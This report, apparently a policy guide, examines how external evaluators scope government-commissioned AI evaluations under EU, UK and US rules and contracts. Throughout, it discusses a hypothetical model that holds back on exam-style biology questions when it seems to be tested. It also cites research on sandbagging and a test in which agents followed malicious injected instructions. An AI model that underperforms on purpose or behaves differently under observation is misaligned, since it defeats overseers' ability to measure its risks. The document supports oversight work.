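# How External Evaluators Should Scope Government-Commissioned Evaluations of AI Models

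## Who commissions AI evaluations and what there is to decide

A model evaluation is a test or set of tests of what an AI model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. The companies that build the most capable models run their own evaluations. Governments now also pay outside organisations to evaluate models, above all to find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. An organisation that takes on this work has to decide whether to answer only the government's questions or also look into matters that nobody asked about.

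*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word evaluation for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation running it. Verification means confirming one particular claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. An audit is a systematic examination by a qualified party that ends in an assurance that the company's information is accurate or that the company meets a given standard. An evaluation provides much less assurance. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, describes independent evaluations as snapshots and the science as too young for them to certify that a system is safe.

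AISI's methods differ mostly in cost and realism. At the cheap end is a bank of questions, with answers that a second model grades against an expert's marking scheme. Agent evaluations give the model tools and a task of many steps, for instance finding a string of text hidden somewhere in a target computer system. In red teaming, experts spend time with the model probing its abilities and its safeguards. Human uplift studies compare people working with the model against people working with existing tools such as internet search, and "uplift" is the difference the model makes to them. Governments care enough about uplift to be writing guidance on it: the US National Institute of Standards and Technology opened a draft for comment in November 2026, under the heading NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" is for super intelligence, the Trump administration's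 preferred term for AI.)

In a hypothetical case, a government commissions a study of whether an AI model helps people with no laboratory training do dangerous biology. The evaluator gives the model a set of exam-style questions, then runs an uplift study in which volunteers use it on harmless tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones. The model gives vague or wrong answers to the exam-style questions but full, correct answers when volunteers type much the same problems clumsily in the middle of a task. The evaluator begins to suspect that the model behaves differently when it is being tested, a question outside the commissioned study.

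The suspicion is plausible. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, cites work on "sandbagging", in which people prompt or train a model to hide particular capabilities. AISI has also warned that someone might in future manipulate models to fail specific tests.

### Why governments buy evaluations

Besides AISI, the relevant public bodies are the EU AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, monitors compliance with the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and may evaluate those models. CAISI, a unit of NIST, tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

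CAISI and AISI do a lot of testing with their own staff. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Thurnherr and colleagues compare in-house and outside options for writing the tests, which they separate from running and interpreting them, though they admit that the boundary blurs. Government staff working alone are independent of the companies and can use classified information, but the work is expensive and does nothing to build up a field of outside evaluators. Joint work with contracted experts brings in rare skills but takes effort to coordinate. Grants to independent groups leave room for experiment, but the government sees less of how the test was developed. The model's developer has the expertise to write the test at low cost, but also has the most to gain from a good result.

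In their memo, Thurnherr and colleagues discuss an example close to the invented biology case. They would keep a test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for an advanced bioweapon inside government, because it may need classified information and deep access to the model. A study of whether a model helps people through unclassified information needs neither, but it does need biosecurity specialists, who are few. For such studies, they would have governments fund several outside groups and perhaps also require developers to build tests that others can check.

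SecureBio (2026), a group that assesses biological threats, announced that the AI Office had chosen it to develop biological evaluations and that it already held an award from CAISI for similar work. It belongs to a consortium that will work for the AI Office for three years on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The research nonprofit FAR.AI leads the consortium and described the work in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026).

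The pool of suppliers seems small. SaferAI, another member of that consortium, also received £63,542.92 from the British government to review AISI's own risk assessment methods. The award notice from the UK's science department, DSIT (2025), lists a single bid and cites technical grounds for the lack of competition. The contract included no model testing, so it is only indirect evidence about the market for evaluations.

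Budgets are also a constraint, at least in the United States. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's budget at almost six times CAISI's. On either figure, CAISI would struggle to keep specialists in every field where a model might be dangerous. Brundage and colleagues add that governments have trouble retaining such people and keeping pace with the technology. They also argue for private auditing on political grounds, because it keeps any single institution from holding all the power over AI oversight.

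### The commissioner, the external evaluator and the developer

The commissioner is the government body that orders an evaluation and receives the results. The developer ("provider" in the EU AI Act) is the company whose model is tested. The external evaluator is an organisation or expert outside both. AISI and CAISI can each have more than one of these roles. AISI calls itself a third-party evaluator when its own staff test a model, because it is outside the company, but it is a commissioner when it pays someone else to do the testing.

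A commissioner wants a usable answer in time to act on it. The AI Office can take drastic action. The European Commission's tender notice, *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, mentions the power to request that a developer restrict a model's availability. A commissioner may also know things about terrorists or hostile states that it cannot share, so evaluators may not know why it is asking a question.

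The external evaluator knows what its methods can and cannot show and has read the transcripts. It also wants to be paid, protect its reputation and win more work. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that evaluators who depend on repeat business from AI companies have a reason to produce favourable assessments. By analogy, dependence on a government client could plausibly have a similar effect.

Developers know the most about the model, including how they trained it, what their internal tests found, and what safeguards it has. They want to release on schedule and keep their secrets, but they also benefit if somebody finds a fault before their customers do. In the biology case, only the evaluator has noticed the mismatch, only the developer can explain it, and only the commissioner knows what decision depends on the uplift figure.

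Much of the writing on outside testing concerns evaluations commissioned by the developer rather than a government. In these evaluations, the developer picks the evaluator and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Brundage and colleagues found that they typically run under confidential, custom contracts whose terms regulators and the public rarely see, and that companies sometimes don't name the evaluators they used.

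The law can also require a developer to pay for an audit. Public authorities then set the rules, so the developer has much less room to narrow the examination. Financial auditing works this way, and Brundage and colleagues want something similar for AI. By their definition, frontier AI auditing did not yet exist at the end of 2025.

When a government commissions an evaluation, it pays the evaluator instead of the model's developer doing so. This removes the evaluator's most obvious reason to go easy on the model. The government may still not want bad news, so evidence from the other two arrangements only partly applies.

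### Three decisions inside the word "scope"

People who argue about an evaluation's scope are often arguing about different things. They may mean which questions the evaluation covers, what methods and access the evaluator uses to answer them, or which findings the evaluator reports and to whom. A different party can control each of these.

A chemistry test that the company Scale AI built with CAISI shows the division fairly cleanly. As FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) tells it, Scale asked which area of national security to begin with and the government chose chemistry. Scale then produced 600 questions on chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses, with experts to curate and review them, and ran about 30 models on the result. Its head of policy said that analysing the report and making policy decisions must be the government's job.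 So the government set the topic, the company designed the instrument, and the conclusions go back to the government. (The legal form was a joint research agreement, so this is a near relative of a paid commission.)

In the biology case, the set question, which the commissioner wrote into the task, is whether the model gives novices uplift. How widely the model's behaviour changes under test is an own-initiative question, which the evaluator adds. The mismatch that prompted it is only partly an out-of-scope finding. If the model holds back on anything that resembles a test, the uplift figure may be too low, and an honest answer to the set question should include that warning. Finding out whether the model also holds back in tests of hacking ability, or whether something in its training caused the behaviour, is a separate inquiry that needs its own time and resources.

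The evaluator's access to the model can decide such matters without anyone intending it. AISI says that to do good work it needs a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse requests, the ability to switch safeguards off, a way to train the model further, and technical discussions with the developer's staff. NIST reports that developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators get only the access an ordinary user has. With only that access, the evaluator in the biology case could document the mismatch but probably not explain it. The developer usually grants the access, so it can determine how well anyone answers the question even though it didn't write it.

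Evaluators may also expand their methods while the question stays the same. AISI has described a tiered approach, still a work in progress when it wrote, that sets out in advance when to test in more depth. Testers start with quick automated tests that take a few days. If the results are concerning or surprising, they move on to one or two weeks of work that includes manual probing. Large jumps in capability or further concerning results lead to several weeks of work with full expert red teaming and possibly an uplift study.

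Reporting is the decision that outsiders most easily overlook, and events in Washington in 2026 showed that testing can continue without public reporting. In June, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. The testing continued, and in November AP still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. The general rules for testing can also go unpublished. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August and did not release it.

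Findings can be shared with selected readers, as well as published or withheld. Brundage and colleagues suggest full reports for a company's board and in some cases its regulator, with redacted ones for everyone else. In the biology case, the developer is the one who could fix the fault, so requiring findings to go only to the commissioner might delay the repair. AISI wrote that it was still working out how to tell developers about findings that touch on national security.

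### Four positions an evaluator can take

The narrowest position is that the evaluator should answer only the questions it was given. In the biology case, the evaluator would report its uplift figure and warn that the figure may be too low, but would not spend more time finding out why.

Alternatively, the evaluator can negotiate the questions before signing and then keep to them. For example, it might propose an extra item on whether the model performs differently when a prompt resembles a test. If the commissioner agrees, the item becomes a set question, and the list is then closed. The EU consortium's plan is partly similar, since FAR.AI says it will hold workshops with the AI Office to produce the risk models and scenarios that later evaluations will draw on. AISI also commits in advance. Before a model arrives, it documents and approves its experiments, including a draft report and the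 kind of headline statements to expect, and leaves only details such as the final prompts open. The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to think of the extra item in advance.

A third option is for the evaluator to answer the set questions and reserve part of the budget or time for its own. With, say, a tenth of its hours free, it could rerun a sample of the exam questions in a volunteer's wording and see whether the gap remains. Parts of the EU work resemble this option. SecureBio is to develop custom evaluations where coverage of biological threats is incomplete, and FAR.AI will regularly brief the Commission on new models, sources of risk and ways of drawing out a model's abilities. However, neither announcement mentions a budget for the evaluator's own questions, and announcements are weaker evidence of the terms than contracts.

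The evaluator has the most freedom when it chooses the questions itself and the commissioner only pays and perhaps names a broad field. It might then decide that a model behaving differently under test would undermine every other result, spend most of the money on that, and leave the question about novices for later. AISI says third-party evaluators get their legitimacy partly from having no conflicts of interest when they choose which risks to test. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria and adjust the scope as issues emerge, though within a standardised process. Neither text is about contractors commissioned by a government, so both support this arrangement only by analogy.

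All four positions concern which questions an evaluator investigates, and an evaluator can combine any of them with different reporting rules. It might refuse to investigate anything beyond the novice study but still insist on telling the commissioner, in writing, about everything odd it noticed. Or it might be free to study whatever it chooses, under a contract that allows only one office to read the results.

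## What laws and government contracts let an evaluator do

Laws and contracts can rule out some of these positions before the evaluator has any say. The EU has published the most detailed rules. For Britain and the United States, the public record is mostly procurement notices and announcements, which give a contract's purpose and sometimes its price, but seldom its terms.

### The AI Office's power to evaluate

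Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate models for two purposes, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. The office can check whether a developer is meeting its obligations, if the information it has already gathered from the company isn't enough. It can also investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The current wording, with amendments up to July 2026, is in the European Commission's online *Article 92*.

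The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation "on its behalf", so the expert has no evaluation power of its own and no separate right to demand anything from the developer. The Commission requests access to the model, and its request must state the legal basis, the purpose, the reasons, and the fines for failing to provide access. The Commission sets the purpose, though it could ask the expert to help draft it.

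The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the practical details. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), an online copy of the text. When the Commission demands access to a model, its decision must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions, and set a deadline. The access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, and can extend to the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The developer must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of the testers' activity.

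How far an expert could pursue a question of their own therefore depends a good deal on how the Commission words its objective. Suppose the objective in the biology case is to find out whether the model gives novices uplift. Checking whether the model holds back in biology tests serves that objective, and even a request for the weights might be appropriate. Checking for this in hacking tests falls outside it, so the Commission would need a broader objective or a second decision.

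The limits on the expert's work can arguably be read more loosely. A separate paragraph of the regulation obliges developers to provide every element of the model that the Commission needs for the purposes in Article 92, which include the very broad one of investigating systemic risk. But a developer that wanted to resist would probably cite the narrower wording of the decision it had received, and it's unclear who would win.

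The regulation neither allows nor forbids experts to add questions. An expert who wants that freedom would have to get it from the Commission in the terms of appointment.

In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) proposed several changes to the March 2026 draft that would have affected scope. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. One proposal was to make evaluations longer, particularly when the appointed experts say they need more time. The adopted text sets no minimum length and gives experts no right to an extension. I expect this to matter for own-initiative questions, since they are the obvious thing to drop when time runs short.

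Uuk also wanted the rules to state that the Commission can test a model both with and without its safety measures. The adopted list of access types doesn't explicitly include a version without safety measures, but it is open-ended and includes permission to modify the system's state while testers interact with it. To show how poor access can affect a result, Uuk cited an evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging" and that it lacked information it needed to interpret the results.

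Uuk asked that the Commission publish a redacted summary of the findings after each evaluation. The adopted text does not require this, and it does not give experts a right to publish anything themselves.

### Who can serve as an expert

The Commission can find experts by publishing a call for expressions of interest. It may keep a standing list of people who respond and appoint from that list without a further selection procedure. It can also appoint members of its scientific panel directly, or run a public procurement.

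When the European Commission judges whether an expert is independent of developers, it must consider shared ownership, governance, management, staff and resources, and the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider the expert's earlier appointments as an evaluator for the Commission, though it isn't clear whether these count for or against the expert. A developer can object to the expert appointed to test its model, but only on the ground that the expert doesn't meet the legal criteria.

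These rules are somewhat stricter than the March draft. Uuk complained that the draft required no declaration of interests and asked for a rule on removing experts who lose their independence. The adopted regulation requires declarations and allows, but doesn't require, the Commission to remove such experts. It doesn't ban evaluators from going to work for a developer soon afterwards, although Uuk had wanted a 12-month ban. It also doesn't require the Commission to publish the experts' declarations, although the EU's medicines and food safety agencies publish those of their experts.

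The criteria don't cover independence from the commissioning body, which matters at least as much as independence from developers for an evaluator's freedom to ask questions. The Commission can dismiss an expert who loses independence from developers, fails to protect confidential information or turns out not to meet the criteria. Asking an unwelcome question isn't a listed ground for dismissal. But experts on the standing list aren't guaranteed further work, so the Commission could stop choosing an expert whose additions it found inconvenient.

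### Qualified alerts, for concerns the Commission did not raise

The EU rules expressly give one group of outsiders, the scientific panel, the right to raise concerns that nobody asked about. The panel advises the AI Office and national authorities, and the European Commission lists 60 members, most of them academics. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. An alert about a risk can lead to an evaluation under Article 92.

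Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), panel members may prepare an alert on their own initiative at any time. A simple majority of the panel must then support it, which means at least 31 people if all 60 seats are full. The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete alert. If it asks for more information, the alert doesn't count as complete until the information arrives. The AI Office then either acts, for example by requesting documents or evaluating the model, or closes the alert.

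Preparing an alert is likely to be hard work for little reward. The regulation provides pay for panel tasks the AI Office requests, but not for tasks members take up themselves. The panel also can't demand documents from a developer. If at least a third of the panel agrees, the member in charge of a task can ask the AI Office to have the Commission request the documents. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate.

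A contractor that finds something worrying has no right to issue a qualified alert. It can tell the AI Office directly, but the Office then has no two-week deadline and no duty to decide anything. It could also take its concern to the panel, which may hold a hearing with stakeholders if at least three members want one. The Commission has to publish the conclusions, so a hearing is a poor place to discuss confidential test results.

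Some contractors have a personal link to the panel; for example, Adam Gleave, a founder of FAR.AI, is a member. But members serve in a personal capacity and have to keep what they learn confidential. If the Commission appoints a member to evaluate a model, it must check whether this would compromise the person's current work for the panel. If it would, another member takes over that work. A contractor therefore can't rely on a panel seat to get its findings heard.

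The panel can also discuss problems that go beyond any single evaluation. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting about incidents in which people lost control of models and about whether humans can still monitor what models do. The European Commission doesn't report whether an alert followed.

### The €9.08 million tender

Most of the publicly known outside work for the AI Office comes from one tender for "technical assistance", worth €9.08 million according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Werner (2025), in *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, reported that the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, financed the tender and that bids were due by 25 August 2025.

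The tender has six lots, and bidders could compete for each separately. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a forum post by a procurement adviser, gives their budgets:

| Lot | Budget |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million |
| Cyber offence | €2 million |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million |
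| Software for testing models as agents | €1.08 million |

The European Commission's notice lists a set of tasks common to the five lots on risks. Contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to describe how harm could occur and to set thresholds. They build new evaluation tools that are private to the Commission, fit existing public tests into the same framework, and write a standard procedure and reporting template. They also carry out complex evaluations such as red teaming and uplift studies "on demand", and brief the AI Office regularly on new models, sources of risk and incidents.

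A contractor's influence over the questions varies a lot between these tasks. It is probably greatest in the workshops, where the contractor can argue for a scenario before anyone has designed a test. In the briefings, the contractor can raise things nobody asked about, including an odd result from its own work. But for the complex evaluations, the AI Office decides what to order. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that won the sociotechnical lot, likewise expects to carry out ad hoc evaluations "as required".

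The division into lots could also separate related findings. The forum post describes the loss-of-control lot as covering systems that become deceptive, so the evaluator's suspicion in the biology case arguably belongs there, while a check on hacking tests belongs under cyber offence. Different contractors may hold those lots, so somebody at the AI Office would have to notice the connection and pass the finding on.

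FAR.AI leads a consortium of three members and three subcontractors. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* lists the subcontractors as GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for expertise on CBRN weapons, and Equistamp for evaluation engineering. FAR.AI is also a red-teaming subcontractor on the manipulation lot, so it could at least spot connections between CBRN risks and manipulation.

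SecureBio will supply tests it has already made, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and measure how human experts perform on the same material. Technopolis Group is working on the sociotechnical lot until the end of 2028 with the research organisation TNO, several smaller firms, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Technopolis had earlier helped the AI Office prepare the code of practice for general-purpose models.

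The budget limits what a reserved share could fund. If the lot led by FAR.AI uses its full €1.8 million over three years, its six organisations will have €600,000 a year between them. Reserving a tenth would set aside €60,000 a year, which would probably pay for rerunning exam questions in a volunteer's wording, but hardly for a new uplift study.

The notice doesn't cover changes to the tasks during the contract, or ownership and publication of the results. Those terms would be in the full specifications and the signed contracts. Keeping the new tools private makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass, but that doesn't mean a contractor can never publish what it learned by using them. The Commission's template service contracts normally give the EU ownership of the results, so a contractor that wants to publish should raise this before signing.

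It is also uncertain whether these contractors count as independent experts under Article 92. The notice mentions that article, and the 2026 regulation allows the Commission to appoint experts through a procurement. But the contractors won their contracts months before the regulation took effect. They may not need to be appointed as experts to build a test for the AI Office, but they probably do to test a developer's model using the Commission's legal powers.

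### British contracts

The British government has contracted out both narrow and very broad tasks. DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024) invited bids for a 12-month contract, worth an estimated £950,000, to develop AISI's tests in chemistry and biology. The deliverables excerpted in the notice include help with calibrating automated graders, support for a human uplift study, and "compliance evaluations". These are parts of a programme that AISI had already designed, at least in outline. The notice also allowed "variants", meaning bids that depart from the stated requirements, so an evaluator worried about models that recognise tests could have offered in its bid to study the problem. Any work before the award would have been at the evaluator's own expense, since DSIT accepted no liability for it.

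DSIT's *Accessible Cyber Attacks Evaluations and Research* gave the supplier more of the design work. The task included "designing evaluations (i.e. sets of specific questions)" for priority capabilities, justifying why the evaluations were robust, and giving feedback on other evaluations by DSIT. That lets an evaluator criticise the commissioner's tests as part of the paid work. But writing test questions is a decision about method, and whoever chooses the priority capabilities still controls most of the scope.

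The broadest British task was in cyber security and autonomy. In July 2025, Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation, won a contract to provide research and evaluations that would help decision-makers understand AI security risks, their impacts and how to reduce them. Almost any question an evaluator chose to study about hacking or autonomous models would fit that description. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) lists an initial value of £2.5 million and a total of £5 million. The difference may allow AISI to order more work later. It isn't clear from the published description who picks the individual studies, and AISI may well do so. DSIT received 18 bids, so there is more competition in this area than the single bid for the review of AISI's methods would suggest.

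That review, which SaferAI won the contract to do, is unusual because AISI was the subject and its parent department, DSIT, was the customer. An evaluator in that position has particular reason to care who chooses the questions. DSIT's award notice describes the task in one line, without specifying which methods SaferAI would examine, whether it could add others or whether anyone would publish the review.

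British contracts can change while the work is under way. Contracts Finder (2024), the government's procurement website, lists a direct award for cyber evaluation, analysis of safeguards and advice at what was then the AI Safety Institute. The work began in February 2024, and in April the government changed the contract's end date and amended its value to £293,151. The entry doesn't include the reason. The evaluator may have found something worth pursuing, or the original work may have taken longer than expected.

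### American agreements and the testing of Chinese models

Very little is public about the terms of American contracts. SecureBio describes its award from CAISI as a major government contract for biological threat evaluations, but does not disclose the evaluation questions, price or reporting rules.

The better-known agreement is the one Scale AI announced in February 2025 with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. The two were to develop testing methods together. Developers could volunteer their models for Scale to test and choose whether to share the results with government institutes. Joint development gives the outside organisation more influence than an ordinary purchase would, but in the chemistry test that came out of the relationship, the government chose the field and Scale wrote the questions.

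Under one common form of this arrangement in US law, the cooperative research and development agreement, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities to its partner, but not funds. A partner that funds its own work can more easily insist on its own question, though it may also have commercial reasons for choosing that question.

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models are the clearest American example of government policy setting an evaluation's questions. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. It also called for assessments of adversaries' AI systems, covering their security weaknesses, their capabilities compared with American systems, and how widely people have adopted them.

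About two months later, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The evaluation followed the plan closely, comparing the models with American ones on performance, cost, security, censorship and adoption. In one test, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

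The political origin of the questions limits what a reader can learn from the evaluation as a whole, though it doesn't make that measurement wrong. A test for Communist Party narratives, for instance, won't detect an American model's slant on American politics. CAISI is part of the government and did this work itself, so the case is only indirect evidence of what an outside contractor may do. But a contractor given the same questions would have produced a report with the same gaps.

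### How procurement law limits extra work

Procurement law may restrict adding the evaluator's extra question to the contract, even if the commissioner is willing to pay for it. Governments have to give suppliers a fair chance to compete, and they could evade that duty by awarding a small contract and then enlarging it for a favoured firm.

The Commission's own purchases come under the EU's Financial Regulation, which allows it to modify a contract without a new competition only in certain cases, and never to alter the contract's subject matter. The Commission can buy additional services that have become necessary if changing contractor would be technically unworkable and would substantially duplicate costs. It can also pay for needs that a diligent authority couldn't have foreseen. In both cases the price can rise by no more than half the initial value. Smaller changes are easier if they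 stay below both 10% of the initial value of a service contract and the threshold at which EU procurement rules require a full tender.

For a contract of €1.8 million, half is €900,000 and 10% is €180,000. The threshold for a full tender is about €140,000, which is below the 10% figure, so it would be the effective limit on a small change. A short study of why a model gives worse answers to biology exam questions would cost well under that limit and stay within the contract's subject matter. A study of hacking tests might fall outside the subject matter, however little it cost.

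The Commission may not need to modify the contract if the extra question falls within the "on demand" evaluations it has already bought, so evaluators have a strong reason to get broad wording into the original task. British law also limits substantial changes to public contracts, so the same reasoning applies in Britain.

These rules restrict what the Commission can pay for, but they don't stop a contractor from spending its own money on a question. The contractor would still need access to the model, and Article 92 provides that access only to serve the Commission's objectives.

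In the United States, many federal contracts allow the government to order changes within the contract's general scope and adjust the price to match. Only an authorised contracting officer can give that order. If a scientist at CAISI says an odd result sounds worth investigating, that doesn't change the contract, and an evaluator who investigates it may never get paid for the work. Work beyond the general scope normally needs a new procurement.

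US law limits when federal agencies can accept free work. The Antideficiency Act, which stops agencies from spending money that Congress hasn't approved, also forbids officials to accept voluntary services unless another law authorises them or an emergency threatens life or property. Congress was worried that people would work without a contract and later demand payment. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, therefore treats free work as acceptable if the provider has agreed in writing beforehand never to ask for payment. An American evaluator that wants to run an extra study for free should sign such an agreement first.

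Reporting an out-of-scope finding is much less likely to cause trouble under any of these rules. In the biology case, the evaluator noticed the mismatch while doing work the government had already bought. Describing the mismatch adds a paragraph to the report but isn't a new service, so the government has nothing extra to order or pay for.

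## The arguments for keeping to the set questions and for adding others

Finding out what caused an odd result takes days, and most of the disagreement about scope is over whether evaluators should spend that time. Very little of the evidence comes from government contracts for AI evaluation. Government institutes have published fairly relevant advice on planning tests, but the economic theory is about employers and workers and applies only by analogy.

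### The decision the answer has to serve

A commissioner orders an evaluation to help it make a decision, such as whether to press a developer to restrict a model. It knows its options, its deadline and how much evidence it needs to act. An evaluator that doesn't know these things can easily spend a week on an interesting result that doesn't affect the decision.

INESIA, the French National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, opened in January 2025 and joins four French public bodies, including the measurement laboratory LNE (LNE, 2025). It has written a paper on what evaluators should prioritise when time, computing power, access and expertise are short. According to the summary in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the paper recommends that evaluators first establish which decision the work will inform, who will make it, and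 which results would change the next step. They should then run light tests to see whether anything is worth pursuing in depth, and state the limitations in their report.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) likewise recommends identifying the decision an evaluation will inform before designing it. It also includes a question that evaluators could usefully ask any commissioner, which is whether they will rely on this evaluation alone. If so, they will make the decision without any information the evaluation misses. If they also have intelligence reports and the developer's own test results, the same gap may hardly matter. The evaluator usually can't tell which is the case without asking.

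INESIA's advice allows some additions. In the biology case, rerunning the exam questions in a volunteer's clumsy wording could change how far the commissioner trusts the uplift figure, so it passes. Tracing the behaviour back to the model's training passes only if the commissioner could act on the explanation, such as by asking the developer for a fix. Checking whether the model also holds back in hacking tests probably fails, since it wouldn't affect a decision about novices and biology, although another office might badly want to know.

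The advice works less well when the commissioner is considering the wrong decision. For example, if the model behaves differently when it is being tested, the government may have to decide whether to trust any of its earlier evaluations of that model. Nobody had that decision in mind when writing the set questions, so they couldn't have listed the results that would change it.

### Comparing one model with another

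Governments want to know whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one, and AISI calls repeat evaluations essential for tracking capabilities and safeguards over time. If an evaluator changes the questions whenever it notices something interesting, the results for the two models can't be compared.

The fullest official advice on comparability is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, Britain and the United States. The network advises that evaluators should always keep the scoring criteria and graders the same. They may vary the prompts and settings to find out the most a model can do, because a prompt that suits one model can make another perform worse. An evaluator that adjusts its method along the way should record each change, the reason for it and its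 effect. The document covers existing automatically graded tests and excludes human uplift studies, so it applies directly to the exam questions in the biology case but not to the volunteers.

An evaluator can satisfy most of this by running the fixed tests first, unchanged, and putting its own questions in a separate part of the report. AISI reported in February 2026 that members of the same network had already agreed that evaluators should describe each evaluation separately.

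However, separate reporting doesn't fix uneven scrutiny. If an evaluator spends two extra weeks on one company's model, finds that it withholds answers, and spends no extra time on a competitor's, many readers will conclude that the competitor's model is more honest, even though nobody checked. An evaluator that wants to rank models on a question it added has to test all of them on it, which multiplies the work.

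Comparable scores are also almost useless if every new model gets nearly full marks, because the differences between models no longer show up. The evaluator sees the individual answers, so it will probably notice this before the commissioner does. That is a good reason to let the evaluator propose new questions, but not to let it drop the old ones without asking.

### A developer's objection to extra tests

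A developer can compare what the evaluator did with the purpose the European Commission stated when it demanded access. If the two don't match, the argument may shift from the model to the mandate, which a developer with a bad result would often prefer.

Developers can use the EU law principle of proportionality to argue about an evaluation's scope. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, explain that EU measures must be suitable, necessary and balanced. An evaluation is suitable if it tells the regulator enough about the risk, necessary if no less burdensome evaluation would be as effective, and balanced if the burden doesn't clearly outweigh the benefit. The burden includes money, computing power and intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of the model.

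Several of the article's authors work at the AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity. They discuss evaluations that the regulator requires developers to run, so applying their reasoning to a contractor's additions is an analogy. By that analogy, a developer could say that the hacking tests in the biology case weren't suitable, because the Commission learned nothing from them about novices and biology. It could also say that a cheaper test would have done just as well.

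Regulators have some discretion over complex technical assessments, because courts are poorly placed to redo them in hindsight. That discretion belongs to the regulator, so a contractor that adds a test can rely on it if the Commission agreed first, but probably not otherwise.

Mougan and colleagues also describe a way of expanding an evaluation that would be easier to defend. In their cyber security example, a regulator might begin with HonestCyberEval, which shows the model the specific code that contains a flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in realistic conditions, so the regulator can stop. If the model succeeds, the regulator still doesn't know whether it would do so in realistic conditions, and can require BountyBench, which is closer to how security experts work, or CyberGym, which is larger, more realistic and apparently the most expensive of the three.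 They add that, under the EU's precautionary principle, continuing until the evaluators are adequately confident "carries considerable weight". These arguments support investigating a set question more thoroughly much more than they support adding a new subject.

Some additions put no burden on the developer. In the biology case, the evaluator already has transcripts of the exam and of the volunteers' conversations, and can search them for other mismatches without asking for more access. The developer might dislike what the evaluator finds, but it would have little basis for calling the work intrusive.

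The legal argument is weaker where testing is voluntary, as it is in the United States. A developer there can become less cooperative, which may be a more serious threat than a legal challenge because it requires no legal action and leaves no ruling to appeal.

### Unelected contractors and public priorities

How much public money to spend on studying the risks of bioweapons, hacking or manipulation is a political choice. Voters can remove a government that chooses badly, but they have no such power over a contractor. Contractors also have their own interests, and a company that specialises in cyber security will tend to think, perhaps sincerely, that it deserves more study.

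Even some evaluators accept this division. Scale AI has proposed a framework in which the government defines the areas of risk and outside evaluators build and run the tests. The company stands to win work under this proposal, so its support for outside testing deserves little weight, though its willingness to let the government choose the areas deserves somewhat more.

One reply is that asking a question is different from setting a priority. An evaluator that spends five days on test recognition hasn't committed the government to anything, and the commissioner need not act on the result. Elected governments also leave questions out for their own reasons, as the gaps in CAISI's study of Chinese models showed. An evaluator with some freedom could investigate what a government would rather not ask about, although it might risk losing future contracts.

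### What the evaluator knows and the commissioner doesn't

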